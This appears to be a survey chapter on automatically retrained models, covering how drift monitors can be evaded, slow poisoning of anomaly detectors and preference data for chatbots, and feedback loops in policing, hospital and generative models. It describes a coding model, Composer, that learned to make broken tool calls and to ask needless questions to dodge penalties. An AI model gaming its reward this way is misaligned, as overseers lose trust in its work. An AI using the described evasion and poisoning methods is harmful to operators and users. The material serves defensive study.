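Suppose a bank's monitor compares the share of gift-card purchases in the latest 100 payments with the share in the 100 before them. Blocks of 50 gift-card purchases alternate with blocks of 50 ordinary payments. Because this pattern repeats every 100 payments, any 100 consecutive payments contain exactly 50 gift-card purchases. The monitor therefore compares 50% with 50% for as long as the pattern lasts, even though the share jumps between 0% and 100% from one block to the next. If the loop retrained on only the latest 50 payments, the new model's training data might consist entirely of gift-card purchases.

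In the mathematics, a share *f*(*t*) of the data at time *t* comes from one distribution and the rest from another. The detector sees nothing if the average of *f* is the same in both windows for every pair of windows it compares. Which patterns meet this condition depends on the reference window:

- With a sliding reference window of the same length as the newer window, *f* has to repeat with a period equal to that length.
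- With a fixed reference window, *f* has to repeat in the same way once the reference window ends, and its average has to match the average in the reference window.
- With a growing reference window, *f* can vary in any way during the first stretch of data, but then has to stay constant at its average so far.

With unlimited data, as the proof assumes, a detector with a growing window can therefore miss only changes that happened before the comparisons began. A real detector has limited data and can also miss small or recent changes.

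Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 cases, using a window of 100 for the newest data. They ran each setting 500 times. Every stream contained drift, so a perfect detector would have raised an alarm in every run.

| How the stream changes | Fixed reference, 100 cases | Fixed reference, 150 cases | Growing reference | Sliding reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 100 cases throughout | missed | caught | caught | missed |
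| Irregular for 100 cases, then constant | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Irregular for 100 cases, then repeats every 100 | missed | caught | caught | caught |

In the settings marked "missed", the smallest *p*-value anywhere in the stream was at least 0.26 in about nine runs out of ten, so no sensible threshold would have raised an alarm in those runs.

One remedy is to combine detectors with different windows, so that a pattern has to evade all of them at once. A growing window and a sliding window together would have caught all three streams in the table. But sliding windows of 100 and 150 payments would both miss a pattern that repeats every 50, since 50 divides both numbers. Lengths of 100 and 101 share no divisor except 1, so no repeating pattern could match both for long. The other remedy is to test for change inside a single window. In the gift-card example, such a test would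 find a block of 50 gift cards next to a block of 50 ordinary payments.

Detectors that test one feature at a time miss changes in how features occur together. Suppose that of every 100 payments, 20 take place at night and 10 are for gift cards, including two at night. If the eight daytime gift-card payments move to the night and eight night payments for other things move to the day, both totals stay the same and neither test raises an alarm.

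An outsider would struggle to exploit these blind spots. Attackers can add payments but can't move other people's, and ordinary customers would disturb any exact pattern. Starting the pattern would also create a mismatch while the windows covered data from both before and after it began. Hinder and colleagues themselves say the patterns might be numerically unstable.

A detector's failure to register certain changes can also be useful to an operator. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. The detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but with one-week windows the weekly cycle cancelled out and it mainly flagged the leak.

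### Steps too small to notice

Exact cancellation isn't necessary if each step is small. Suppose a monitor compares this week's number of gift-card purchases with last week's and triggers an alarm if it has risen by 5%. An attacker who adds enough purchases to raise the number by 4% a week never sets off the alarm. After a year the number is almost eight times as high, because each week's false data becomes the baseline for the next.

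A monitor with a fixed reference window would raise an alarm in the second week, when the total rise passed 8%. But it would also raise one whenever customers permanently changed their habits. If the operator responded by updating the reference window, the attacker could start again from the new level.

Security researchers call this slow poisoning a boiling-frog attack, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. Drift detection prevents such attacks, according to Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, but this is true only with the right baseline. The guide suggests an alert when an important feature shifts by more than 20%. This alert would stop the attacker in the fifth week if the shift is measured from the original data, but a weekly rise of 4% would never trigger it if each week is compared with the previous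 one. The guide also recommends watching how fast the baseline moves and asking an analyst to approve large changes, which would help more against a hasty attacker than a patient one.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied slow poisoning of a detector that learned the normal traffic of a large computer network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in how traffic on different links rises and falls together. The detector treated traffic that fitted these patterns as normal and the rest as suspicious. The operator retrained it every week because normal traffic changes.

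The attacker wants to flood part of the network later without being noticed. During training, they add extra traffic, known as chaff, along the route they plan to use. PCA fits its model of normal traffic to the largest sources of variation, so the retrained detector treats large swings on that route as normal, and the flood no longer stands out.

The team tested the attack on traffic from Abilene, a US research network, measured every five minutes. On clean data, the detector missed about 4% of the floods. The attack worked best when the attacker added more chaff during periods of heavy traffic. Chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled the share of missed floods, and an average increase of 10% raised it to 24%.

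Those figures are for chaff added within a single training week. In the slow version, the attacker starts with very little and adds more every week, so each retrained detector is a little more tolerant than the last. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, this greatly reduces the amount of chaff and makes the attack only moderately longer. An operator who retrains weekly may have a few more weeks to notice it.

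As a defence, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced ordinary PCA with a version based on robust statistics, which limits how much extreme measurements can influence the result. They reported that poisoning had little effect on the new detector. The defence doesn't depend on recognising which measurements are false, so it can work even when no alarm goes off.

### How far a patient attacker can get

Researchers can calculate exactly how much false data is needed to slowly poison one very simple detector, analysed in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010). The detector averages its training points to find a centre and flags any new point farther from the centre than a set radius. Every point it accepts becomes training data and shifts the centre slightly.

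The attacker wants the detector to accept a target well outside the radius. The best strategy is to send points exactly at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. None of them raises an alarm, and each moves the centre as far as a single accepted point can. The accepted region moves with the centre, so the next point can lie a little farther out.

How quickly this works depends on what the software does with old data. Kloft and Laskov first assume that the attacker supplies every new point. If the software keeps a fixed number *n* of points, and each new point replaces one at the current average, then *i* attack points move the centre by *i*/*n* radii. If the software keeps everything, the centre moves by at most

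ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii,

where *n* is now the number of points at the start. Each new point counts for less as the total grows. The table shows the number of attack points needed when *n* is 1,000.

| Distance the centre moves, in radii | Old data dropped | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | at least 1,718 |
| 2 | 2,000 | at least 6,389 |
| 3 | 3,000 | at least 19,086 |
| 5 | 5,000 | at least 147,413 |

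Suppose the radius is 1 and the target is 3 away from the original centre. Moving the centre all the way to the target takes 3,000 points if the software drops old data and about 19,000 if it keeps everything. But the detector accepts the target as soon as the centre is within 1 of it, so the attacker can stop after 2,000 points in the first case and about 6,400 in the second.

Kloft and Laskov reached similar conclusions for software that drops the oldest point or a random one. They also tried dropping the point most similar to the new one, which should have kept the training set varied. The attacker still made steady progress, and made it faster when the data had more features. In a test with real web requests and 20 types of attack, the centre moved at about half the rate in the "old data dropped" column.

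Keeping all the data would slow the attacker, but it would slow adaptation to a real change in the same way. A larger fixed window is a compromise. Using 10,000 points instead of 1,000 would multiply every number in the table by ten, along with the number of honest points needed to move the centre after a real change.

The prospects for the defender improve if the attacker supplies only part of the data. Let ν be the attacker's share of new points and *D* the distance the centre has moved, in radii. On average, each new point from the attacker pushes the centre outward by 1/*n*, while each honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n*. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, so the expected shift never exceeds

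*D* = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by at most about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 2 radii requires two thirds of the data, and moving it by 3 requires three quarters. In a simulation where the attacker supplied 5% of the points, the centre stayed close to the predicted path over 500,000 updates.

This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points. In practice, a centre that has moved may leave some honest points outside the radius, and their pull disappears. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second rule. If the share of honest points that the detector rejects exceeds a limit α, the software returns to a safe earlier state and pauses its updates. The bound then becomes

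*D* ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν at 5% and α at 1%, the limit rises only from 0.053 to about 0.063.

The result is encouraging, but it assumes that honest data stay centred on the same spot, in which case the operator would have little need to retrain. It also doesn't help against a target that lies just outside the radius, say at 1.04, because a small shift is enough.

An attacker's ability to move a centre depends on their share of the data behind that centre. A fraudster who makes 0.1% of a bank's payments could hardly move a profile of all customers. But many fraud systems also build profiles of individual cards or accounts, and a fraudster who opened an account could supply all of its data.

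### Evidence from a water-treatment plant

Detectors in use today are usually more complex than one defined by a centre and a radius, and some are harder to mislead. In *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, an autoencoder handled contaminated training data better than a PCA detector did. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction is a sign of unfamiliar data, as in Korycki and Krawczyk's detector.

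Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested slow poisoning on an autoencoder that monitored the sensors of a small research water-treatment plant in Singapore. The attacker wants to report a false water level so that a tank overflows or runs dry. To get the detector to accept the false level, they first falsify one sensor's readings in small steps. The operator retrains the detector only on readings that raised no alarm, so the attacker must stay below the alarm threshold throughout. The study assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge of the detector and its retraining schedule.

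The researchers could hide only four of the ten attacks recorded at the plant, and only after shrinking them to between about a third and 70% of their original size. Adding two related sensors to the detector's model stopped three of those four, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the other.

The likely reason is that physical measurements constrain one another. A tank's level depends on the flow into it and on whether the pumps are running. If the attacker controls only the level sensor, the false level has to be plausible given the other readings, which are still true. Card payments have much weaker links of this kind, so a bank shouldn't expect the same protection.

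A later study by the same researchers with Battista Biggio, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), was less reassuring. It simulated seven attacks by changing normal readings from the plant. The simpler of its two poisoning methods hid six of them whether the detector examined two readings at a time or 30, although a low enough alarm threshold could still stop at least one of the six. The seventh, in which the false water level changed gradually, took only one or two false samples to hide at the usual threshold. When the researchers halved the threshold, they could hide it only from a detector that examined two readings at a time. The two studies prepared the data and the attacks differently, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the later one makes it hard to maintain that such detectors can't be poisoned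 gradually.

Many of the poisoning attacks needed more false data than the detector's whole original training set. In tests on artificial signals, the methods could make the detector accept almost any attack if given unlimited time. In a real plant, natural changes would probably undo the poisoning as it progressed, and an operator might notice it.

Kravchik and colleagues also tested ways to make poisoning harder. For one attack on a water-level sensor, increasing the number of consecutive readings the detector examined from 2 to 30 raised the number of false samples the attacker needed from 1 to 15. The longer sequences reduced the detector's F1 score by only about 2%. Lowering the alarm threshold also made poisoning harder, but risked more false alarms.

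Running two detectors at once made the attack even harder. On artificial data, the attacker needed eight false samples to deceive a detector that used short sequences, five to deceive one that used longer sequences, and 62 to deceive both together. This is much like combining windows of different lengths, because false data that pass one detector may trigger the other.

### When more poison helps the defender

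In malware detection, an attacker may have to deceive both a classifier and a drift detector that works differently. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied this setup in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. The classifier judged every program, and the drift detector sent the 500 least familiar ones to an analyst, who would recognise any malware among them. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier accepted the malware and the drift detector left it out of the 500.

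The attacker could submit harmless programs that contained a chosen pattern, but couldn't falsify labels. After retraining, the models might associate the pattern with harmless software and accept malware that contained it. With 100 such programs in the training data, the classifier alone accepted between 87% and 100% of the altered malware in a collection of Windows programs. Poisoning explains little of this result, because the classifier accepted similarly altered malware about as often when its training data were clean.

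Deceiving both models was harder. When the drift detector used an autoencoder, adding more poisoned programs sometimes made the attack less successful. An autoencoder has to reconstruct every program in its training data, but it has limited capacity to represent the differences between them. As poisoned programs accumulated near the typical harmless program, the autoencoder ran short of capacity and placed programs with the attacker's pattern farther away. The drift detector was then more likely to treat them as unfamiliar and send them to the analyst.

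Larger alterations to the malware made the classifier more confident that a program was harmless, but they also produced combinations of features that were absent from the autoencoder's training data. An attacker who considered only the classifier could therefore make the whole attack less likely to succeed.

Other detectors gave less protection. On the Windows programs, an attack without poisoning succeeded much more often when the drift detector used the internal representation of a network similar to the classifier. An input that evades one such model tends to evade the other. A drift detector is therefore a better second line of defence if it learns something different from the model it monitors.

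Yang and colleagues retrained the models once, and every program they added was the attacker's. They didn't test small steps over many rounds, which might avoid crowding the autoencoder. Their results count against the assumption that more false data always help an attacker, but they don't show how well a gradual attack would work.

### Ratings from chatbot users

Many chatbots ask users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can train the next version on those ratings. Because users write the prompts and supply the ratings, outsiders control much of what the model learns from. The harm they can do may seem limited, since they can only reward or punish answers the chatbot already gives.

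*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes a way around this limit. An attacker prompts the chatbot so that it sometimes gives the answer they want, then rewards that answer and punishes the alternatives. After training, the model may give similar answers in ordinary conversations. The attack needed only hundreds of examples, and the effect persisted when the training data also contained honest feedback.

A drift detector would have trouble noticing a few hundred malicious ratings at a company that collects millions, because they would hardly change the average. Honest opinions also differ, so there is often no correct label to compare a rating with. It is less certain that so few ratings would noticeably affect a model trained on millions.

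Results from later experiments vary on how well false preferences carry over to new questions. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned the training data of models that answer questions about images. The data consisted of pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Poisoning 2% of the pairs to promote misleading claims about healthy food succeeded 48.5% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed above 95%, so a monitor tracking that accuracy would have had little to detect.

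*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a weaker effect, even with more poisoned data. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, two language models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to the answers they wrote for new prompts. In both experiments, the attacker wrote the training pairs, which gives far more control than rating a chatbot's answers.

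Neither experiment spread the poison over many rounds. *The Like Trap* (2026) comes closer to slow poisoning, although it concerns a recommendation system. AI models played users who scrolled through posts and liked some, and the system chose further posts by similarity. The attackers prepared 200 posts in five stages. Posts from the first two stages collected likes during the first 100 rounds, and posts from the last stage appeared mainly after that. Most of the models liked the attackers' posts at a higher rate than ordinary ones. A monitor that compared each round with the one before could easily miss a gradual shift like this, just as the bank's weekly comparison missed the growing number of gift cards.

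## Can the loop amplify its own errors?

A retraining loop can go wrong with no attacker and no broken feed, because a model in service influences the data from which its successor learns. This can happen in three ways:

- The model's outputs become labels. Missed frauds, for example, enter the bank's training data as genuine payments.
- The model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Investigators check the payments with the highest scores, so the bank finds out much less about the others.
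- People change their behaviour in response to the model. A lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

### How errors build up

A simple illustration, which does not describe any real system, shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose each retraining adds errors on a share *b* of cases and also passes on a fraction *k* of the previous model's errors. The error rate after round *n* is then

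eₙ = b + k × eₙ₋₁.

If *k* is below 1, the error rate settles at *b*/(1 − *k*), where another round leaves it unchanged. If *k* is 1 or more, the error rate rises to its maximum. The table uses a *b* of 2% and starts from a model with no errors.

| k | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 3.8% | 8.2% | 13.0% | 20% |
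| 1.1 | 2% | 4.2% | 12.2% | 31.9% | 100% |

A good result after the first retraining is weak evidence of how the tenth will turn out, since all three loops start at 2%. When *k* is close to 1, small changes in it also have a large effect on the final error rate. Lowering *k* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves that rate, as would halving *b*. One way to lower *k* is to use labels that don't depend on the model, such as those from a random sample of payments checked by hand.

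### Retraining until the predictions come true

The lender example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which works out the conditions under which repeated retraining stabilizes. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

In their notation, θ stands for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results when that model is in service. The performative risk of a model is its average loss (the penalty for its errors) on the data it brings about:

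PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from deploying this one. Retraining a stable model on that data produces the same model.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three numbers, ε, γ and β. When the model's parameters change by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the best model. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1 and repeated retraining converges to a single stable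 model. The factor corresponds to *k* in the illustration above.

With a stronger response, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0. A traffic forecast could behave like this if every driver avoided the road it predicted would be busy. Abrupt responses are common because many systems act on a cut-off, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses that a stable model may not exist when the response is abrupt. The original theorem also excludes most neural networks because their loss does not curve upward everywhere. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining them can still converge under different assumptions about how the data respond.

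Repeated retraining may settle on a stable model that is still a bad one. Suppose 4% of a lender's customers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate through higher interest. The first model, trained on old loans, predicts 4%. The lender raises interest rates in response and 6% default, so the next model predicts 6% and 7% default. The predicted and actual default rates eventually both settle at 8%. A monitor that compares the two would show a steadily improving model, although at 8% half of the defaults result from the lender's response to the predictions.

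The stable model also has a higher average squared error, 0.074. The error would be 0.040 if the lender predicted no risk and charged the lowest rate, because far fewer customers would default. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model when ε is above γ/(2β). In that example, retraining reliably converges to the worst model available when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

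Weak feedback is much less worrying. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for losses that curve upward enough, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If the data hardly respond to the model, retraining ends close to the best result. The theory assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. But real fraudsters learn, and the world also changes for other reasons. The researchers tested their results on real credit records but simulated how applicants would respond to the lender's model.

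### Patrols that find crime where they look

Some police forces have used software to decide where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they find, and the software uses these records to plan the next patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as drawing balls from an urn.

Red balls stand for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send an officer to the neighbourhood it stands for. If the officer finds a crime, they add a ball of the same colour, which makes that neighbourhood more likely to get the next patrol.

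If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value rather than at half, with odds that depend on the starting numbers. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100%. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime rates would send about 52% to B.

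Residents also report crimes, regardless of where the police are. Ensign and colleagues compared the busiest neighbourhood in Oakland's crime records with the second busiest and with one chosen at random. They used earlier estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates and ran each 1,000-day simulation 1,000 times. The table shows the share of patrols sent to the busiest neighbourhood. The last column applies the paper's formula to its crime rates.

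| Compared with | Share by true crime rate | Patrol finds only | Patrol finds and residents' reports, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest neighbourhood | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
| Random neighbourhood | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

Residents' reports reduce the error from about 40 percentage points to 3–5, even though they make up only half of the weight, but Ensign and colleagues emphasise that they don't remove it completely. Cardholders' disputes could similarly reduce a fraud model's error, because customers can dispute payments that investigators never checked. The benefit depends on whether people report accurately. The simulation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which the researchers doubt is realistic.

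Their remedy is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police should drop 90% of the crimes that patrols find there and 10% of those they find in B. The remaining records then reflect the crime rates rather than where patrols went. The researchers also tested this on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial product that Los Angeles and other cities used, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of records. Its predictions varied wildly between runs and did not approach the true rates without the correction, but fluctuated around the correct values with it.

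A bank could get a similar effect by giving each investigated payment more weight the less likely it was to be checked. A payment that had a 1 in 100 chance of being checked would count a hundred times. Weighting fails for payments that had no chance of being checked, so the bank would also have to check a few low-scoring payments at random.

### When doctors act on a prediction

In a hospital, a wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. If doctors trust the prediction and switch to palliative care, the patient may die, and the hospital's records would then show that the prediction was correct.

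Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, they recorded the patient as dead in the data for the next retraining. A model trained on the first two years and never updated did better than one retrained every year on the altered data. When they left the outcomes unaltered, yearly retraining was clearly better.

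The damage can be so quick because a model's false alarms can outnumber the real deaths in its next training set. Of 1,000 patients, about 100 die and 900 survive. One model in the study started by flagging 20% of survivors, which would be 180 people. If all 180 are recorded as deaths, the next training set would contain about 280 deaths, almost two thirds of them the model's mistakes.

In one simulation, the share of survivors wrongly flagged kept rising through 50 updates while the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, stayed level. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. It stayed level because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, even as more and more survivors scored above the cut-off.

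In a second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues looked for design choices that slow this process. They used the Boston records and public datasets on income and credit risk, and assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm changes the recorded outcome. On the hospital data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score flagged 19% of survivors, but a stricter one that flagged 9% gave better results over the years. Large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models when false alarms were common, because they could fit the corrupted labels more closely.

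Keeping old data helped too. The researchers retrained after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 new cases. Retraining more often did clearly more harm when they used only a sliding window of recent cases, but made no significant difference when they kept all earlier data, including the clean original training set.

Finding the corrupted labels afterwards was difficult. On the credit data, none of the three methods tested did better than chance. On the hospital records, discarding every new case that the model had flagged worked best, but it also removed many correct labels.

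Correct predictions can also spoil the data. If a model correctly warns that a patient is about to die and doctors save the patient, the records show a survivor with all the signs of a dying patient. The next model may learn that those signs are harmless. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They set the model to flag 90% of the patients who died. After one retraining, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%, depending on how often doctors followed its advice and how well the treatment worked.

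Another model can cause the same damage. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicted kidney injury, then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they recommended recording how and when predictions influence treatment, because most remedies depend on that information.

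Evidence from a working hospital suggests a milder effect. CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used their findings to simulate retraining. The AUC changed by less than 2% at any one retraining, although the effect added up over time. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts, whereas the worst-case simulations assume they always comply. A system that blocks cards automatically acts without anyone's agreement, so it would be closer to the worst case.

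### Training on generated data

Generative models can add to their successors' training data when people publish the models' text and images online and developers later collect them. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining on such data can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. Bias grows only to a limited extent if the model produces each kind of output about as often as it appears in the original data. Suppose 70% of the cooks in a set of photographs are women. A model that always gives the likelier answer when unsure would raise that share, while one that answers "woman" 70% of the time would leave it roughly the same.

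Researchers call a serious decline over many such rounds "model collapse", though *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions vary. Much of the disagreement is about what happens to the old data. Under "replace", each model trains only on the previous model's outputs, while under "accumulate", developers add those outputs to all the data they already have.

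Suppose one record in 1,000 shows a rare type of fraud, and a model generates 1,000 new records with the same proportions. The chance that none of them shows the rare type is 37%. If none does and the new records replace the old ones, the rare type is gone for good. If the operator keeps the old records, the original example survives, but the rare type's share of the data can still drift, as the share of red balls does when both neighbourhoods have equal crime rates.

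According to the literature survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that rare events vanished when models were trained indiscriminately on generated content. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that experiments have since found declines in image generators, code models and language models. Researchers including Gerstgrasser and colleagues in 2024 and Kazdan and colleagues in 2025 found that accumulating data can lead to very different results from replacing it. But Barzilai and Shamir showed in 2025 that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026).

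*Context Collapse* describes both extremes of the debate. In one theoretical result, as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Critics say that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training methods. The two positions are partly compatible, because a model that stops improving is still much better than one that becomes useless, and some definitions of collapse include both.

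The latest work tries to find exactly how much real data is needed to avoid collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies a very simple case, in which each round estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve from accumulated data. In this case, the process can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, trained on a mix of generated and fresh data. When fresh data made up only 10% of each round, errors accumulated and the outputs drifted further and further from the original data.

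A bank's fraud model is in a better position than any of these, because the payments are real and only some of the labels come from the model. Its risk depends mainly on how many labels are independent of the model and how much old data the bank keeps.

### A coding model updated every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates Composer, a model that writes and edits code. (Daily Dose of DS dates the account to March 2026.) Cursor, which makes software for programmers, collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions and turns users' reactions into rewards. It adjusts the model to earn more reward, tests the new version for serious declines and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours and runs continuously, without waiting for an alarm.

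Cursor reports that in an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The loop also taught the model two bad habits, one of which was making broken tool calls. Composer uses tools, for example to read files, and the training software originally discarded every example in which it called a tool incorrectly. A broken call on a difficult task therefore avoided the penalty for failing, so the model learned to make such calls. Its behaviour thus determined which outcomes the training data contained. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

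The other problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for poor edits by asking a question instead of editing, because part of the reward depended on edit quality. Asking is often sensible when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much. Without a fix, Composer would have edited code much less often. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

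Both problems arose without anyone manipulating the feedback, and more training with the same rules would have made them worse. If a fall in the editing rate had triggered another round of the same training, that round would have reinforced the habit that caused the fall. Jackson and colleagues argue that each such failure "essentially becomes a bug report", because real users complain when a model cheats. But in both cases, people had to work out what had gone wrong and change the training rules.

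### What alarms add

The policing and hospital simulations retrained at fixed times or after a fixed number of cases, so they don't directly measure what happens when an alarm triggers each round of retraining. The effects of alarms are mostly inferred, though experiments support some steps in the reasoning.

If a retrained model makes more mistakes, an error monitor may start another retraining on data that the bad model has already influenced. In the illustration with a *k* of 0.9, ten rounds raise the error rate from zero to 13%. That would take about ten months on a monthly schedule but only ten weeks if every week's model set off an alarm. Adam and colleagues found that frequent retraining did more harm with a sliding window, which supports this concern. Their results with accumulated data suggest that the concern matters less if the operator keeps the old cases. The burn-in period that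 Sadeghian and colleagues use after each release guards against only the earliest of these alarms.

A good model can also set off an alarm. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would die without treatment, and doctors save 30 of the 60. The records then show only 30 deaths among the flagged patients, so the model appears to have become less accurate because doctors acted on its warnings. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes how treatment prompted by a model makes a real decline in the model's performance harder to detect. If the apparent decline triggered retraining, the new model would learn from the records of patients the old one had helped to save. Training on such records reduced specificity in the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, but their study did not include an alarm, so the whole sequence remains untested.

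In other cases the monitor fails to raise an alarm when it should. Once a model's mistakes have become labels, its measured accuracy can hold steady or even improve. Adam and colleagues warned in 2020 that drift detectors are of limited use here, because the change in the data matches the model's predictions.

Resetting the reference window after each retraining can then hide the damage permanently, because the new baseline includes it. With a *k* of 0.9, no model in the illustration is more than 2 percentage points worse than the one before it, and a detector that resets each time never compares the tenth model with the first. The operator would need a fixed baseline, such as the original model's results on cases with independently checked labels.

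None of these studies measured the effect of resetting a monitor. The closest evidence concerns how far back the training data should go. In 2019, Nestor and colleagues found that refitting a model on only the past year's data worked best after the Boston hospital changed its records system in 2008. But when Adam and colleagues let predictions influence outcomes, the same method was one of the worst they tested.

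## Can checks before release stop a bad model?

Checks before release can stop a bad model only if they can detect what is wrong with it. People who favour automatic retraining and redeployment can accept that some alarms are false and that some outsiders plant data, because they expect a model trained on bad data to fail its tests. The old model would then stay in service, and the operator would lose only the cost of retraining.

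### Format and range checks

The most basic check compares each record with a schema, which lists the fields a record should contain and the values each field may take. For example, an amount must be a positive number, and a country code must appear on a list. The rule on amounts would stop the broken feed that fills the "amount" column with zeros. Schema checks take almost no compute to run.

These checks don't stop false data that look ordinary, such as the payments in cents, and an attacker can choose ordinary values on purpose. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) presents a new attack on models that predict a quantity, such as a price. Some earlier attacks used extreme values, which a filter can reject. Each false point in the new attack does less damage but is harder to detect, and the attacker adds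 more points to make up the difference. The attack got past existing defences without being tailored to any of them. In some cases the defended model did worse than a model with no defence. Most of the defences also require the operator to know what share of the data is false, which is unrealistic.

A filter did better in malware detection. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested one for a detector that continuously takes in new samples. The filter, which combines several models of the same type, caught up to 95.6% of poisoning attempts while keeping most legitimate data. Even at that rate, about one attempt in 23 gets through, and some systems can tolerate very little false data.

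### A firewall that learns from its visitors

A web application firewall blocks requests to a website that look like attacks, usually by comparing them with known attacks. *WAPP* (2026) tests the opposite approach, in which software learns from live traffic what visitors normally type into each field and the firewall blocks everything else. If usernames normally contain only letters and digits, the firewall rejects any with the quotation marks and semicolons that attackers use to inject commands. But attackers' requests may end up among the examples of normal traffic.

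The researchers tried this on the username field of a practice website. They trained the software on 990 legitimate records and a few attacks of the kind an existing firewall might let through, then sent ten test attacks.

| Attacks in the training data | Approximate number | Test attacks admitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% or more | 10 or more | 100% |

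The firewall let in every attack and blocked none of the 15 legitimate usernames in the test, so a release check that used only ordinary traffic would have approved it. On a free-text comment field, the learned rule admitted 30% of the attacks even without poisoning, because genuine comments and attacks use the same punctuation.

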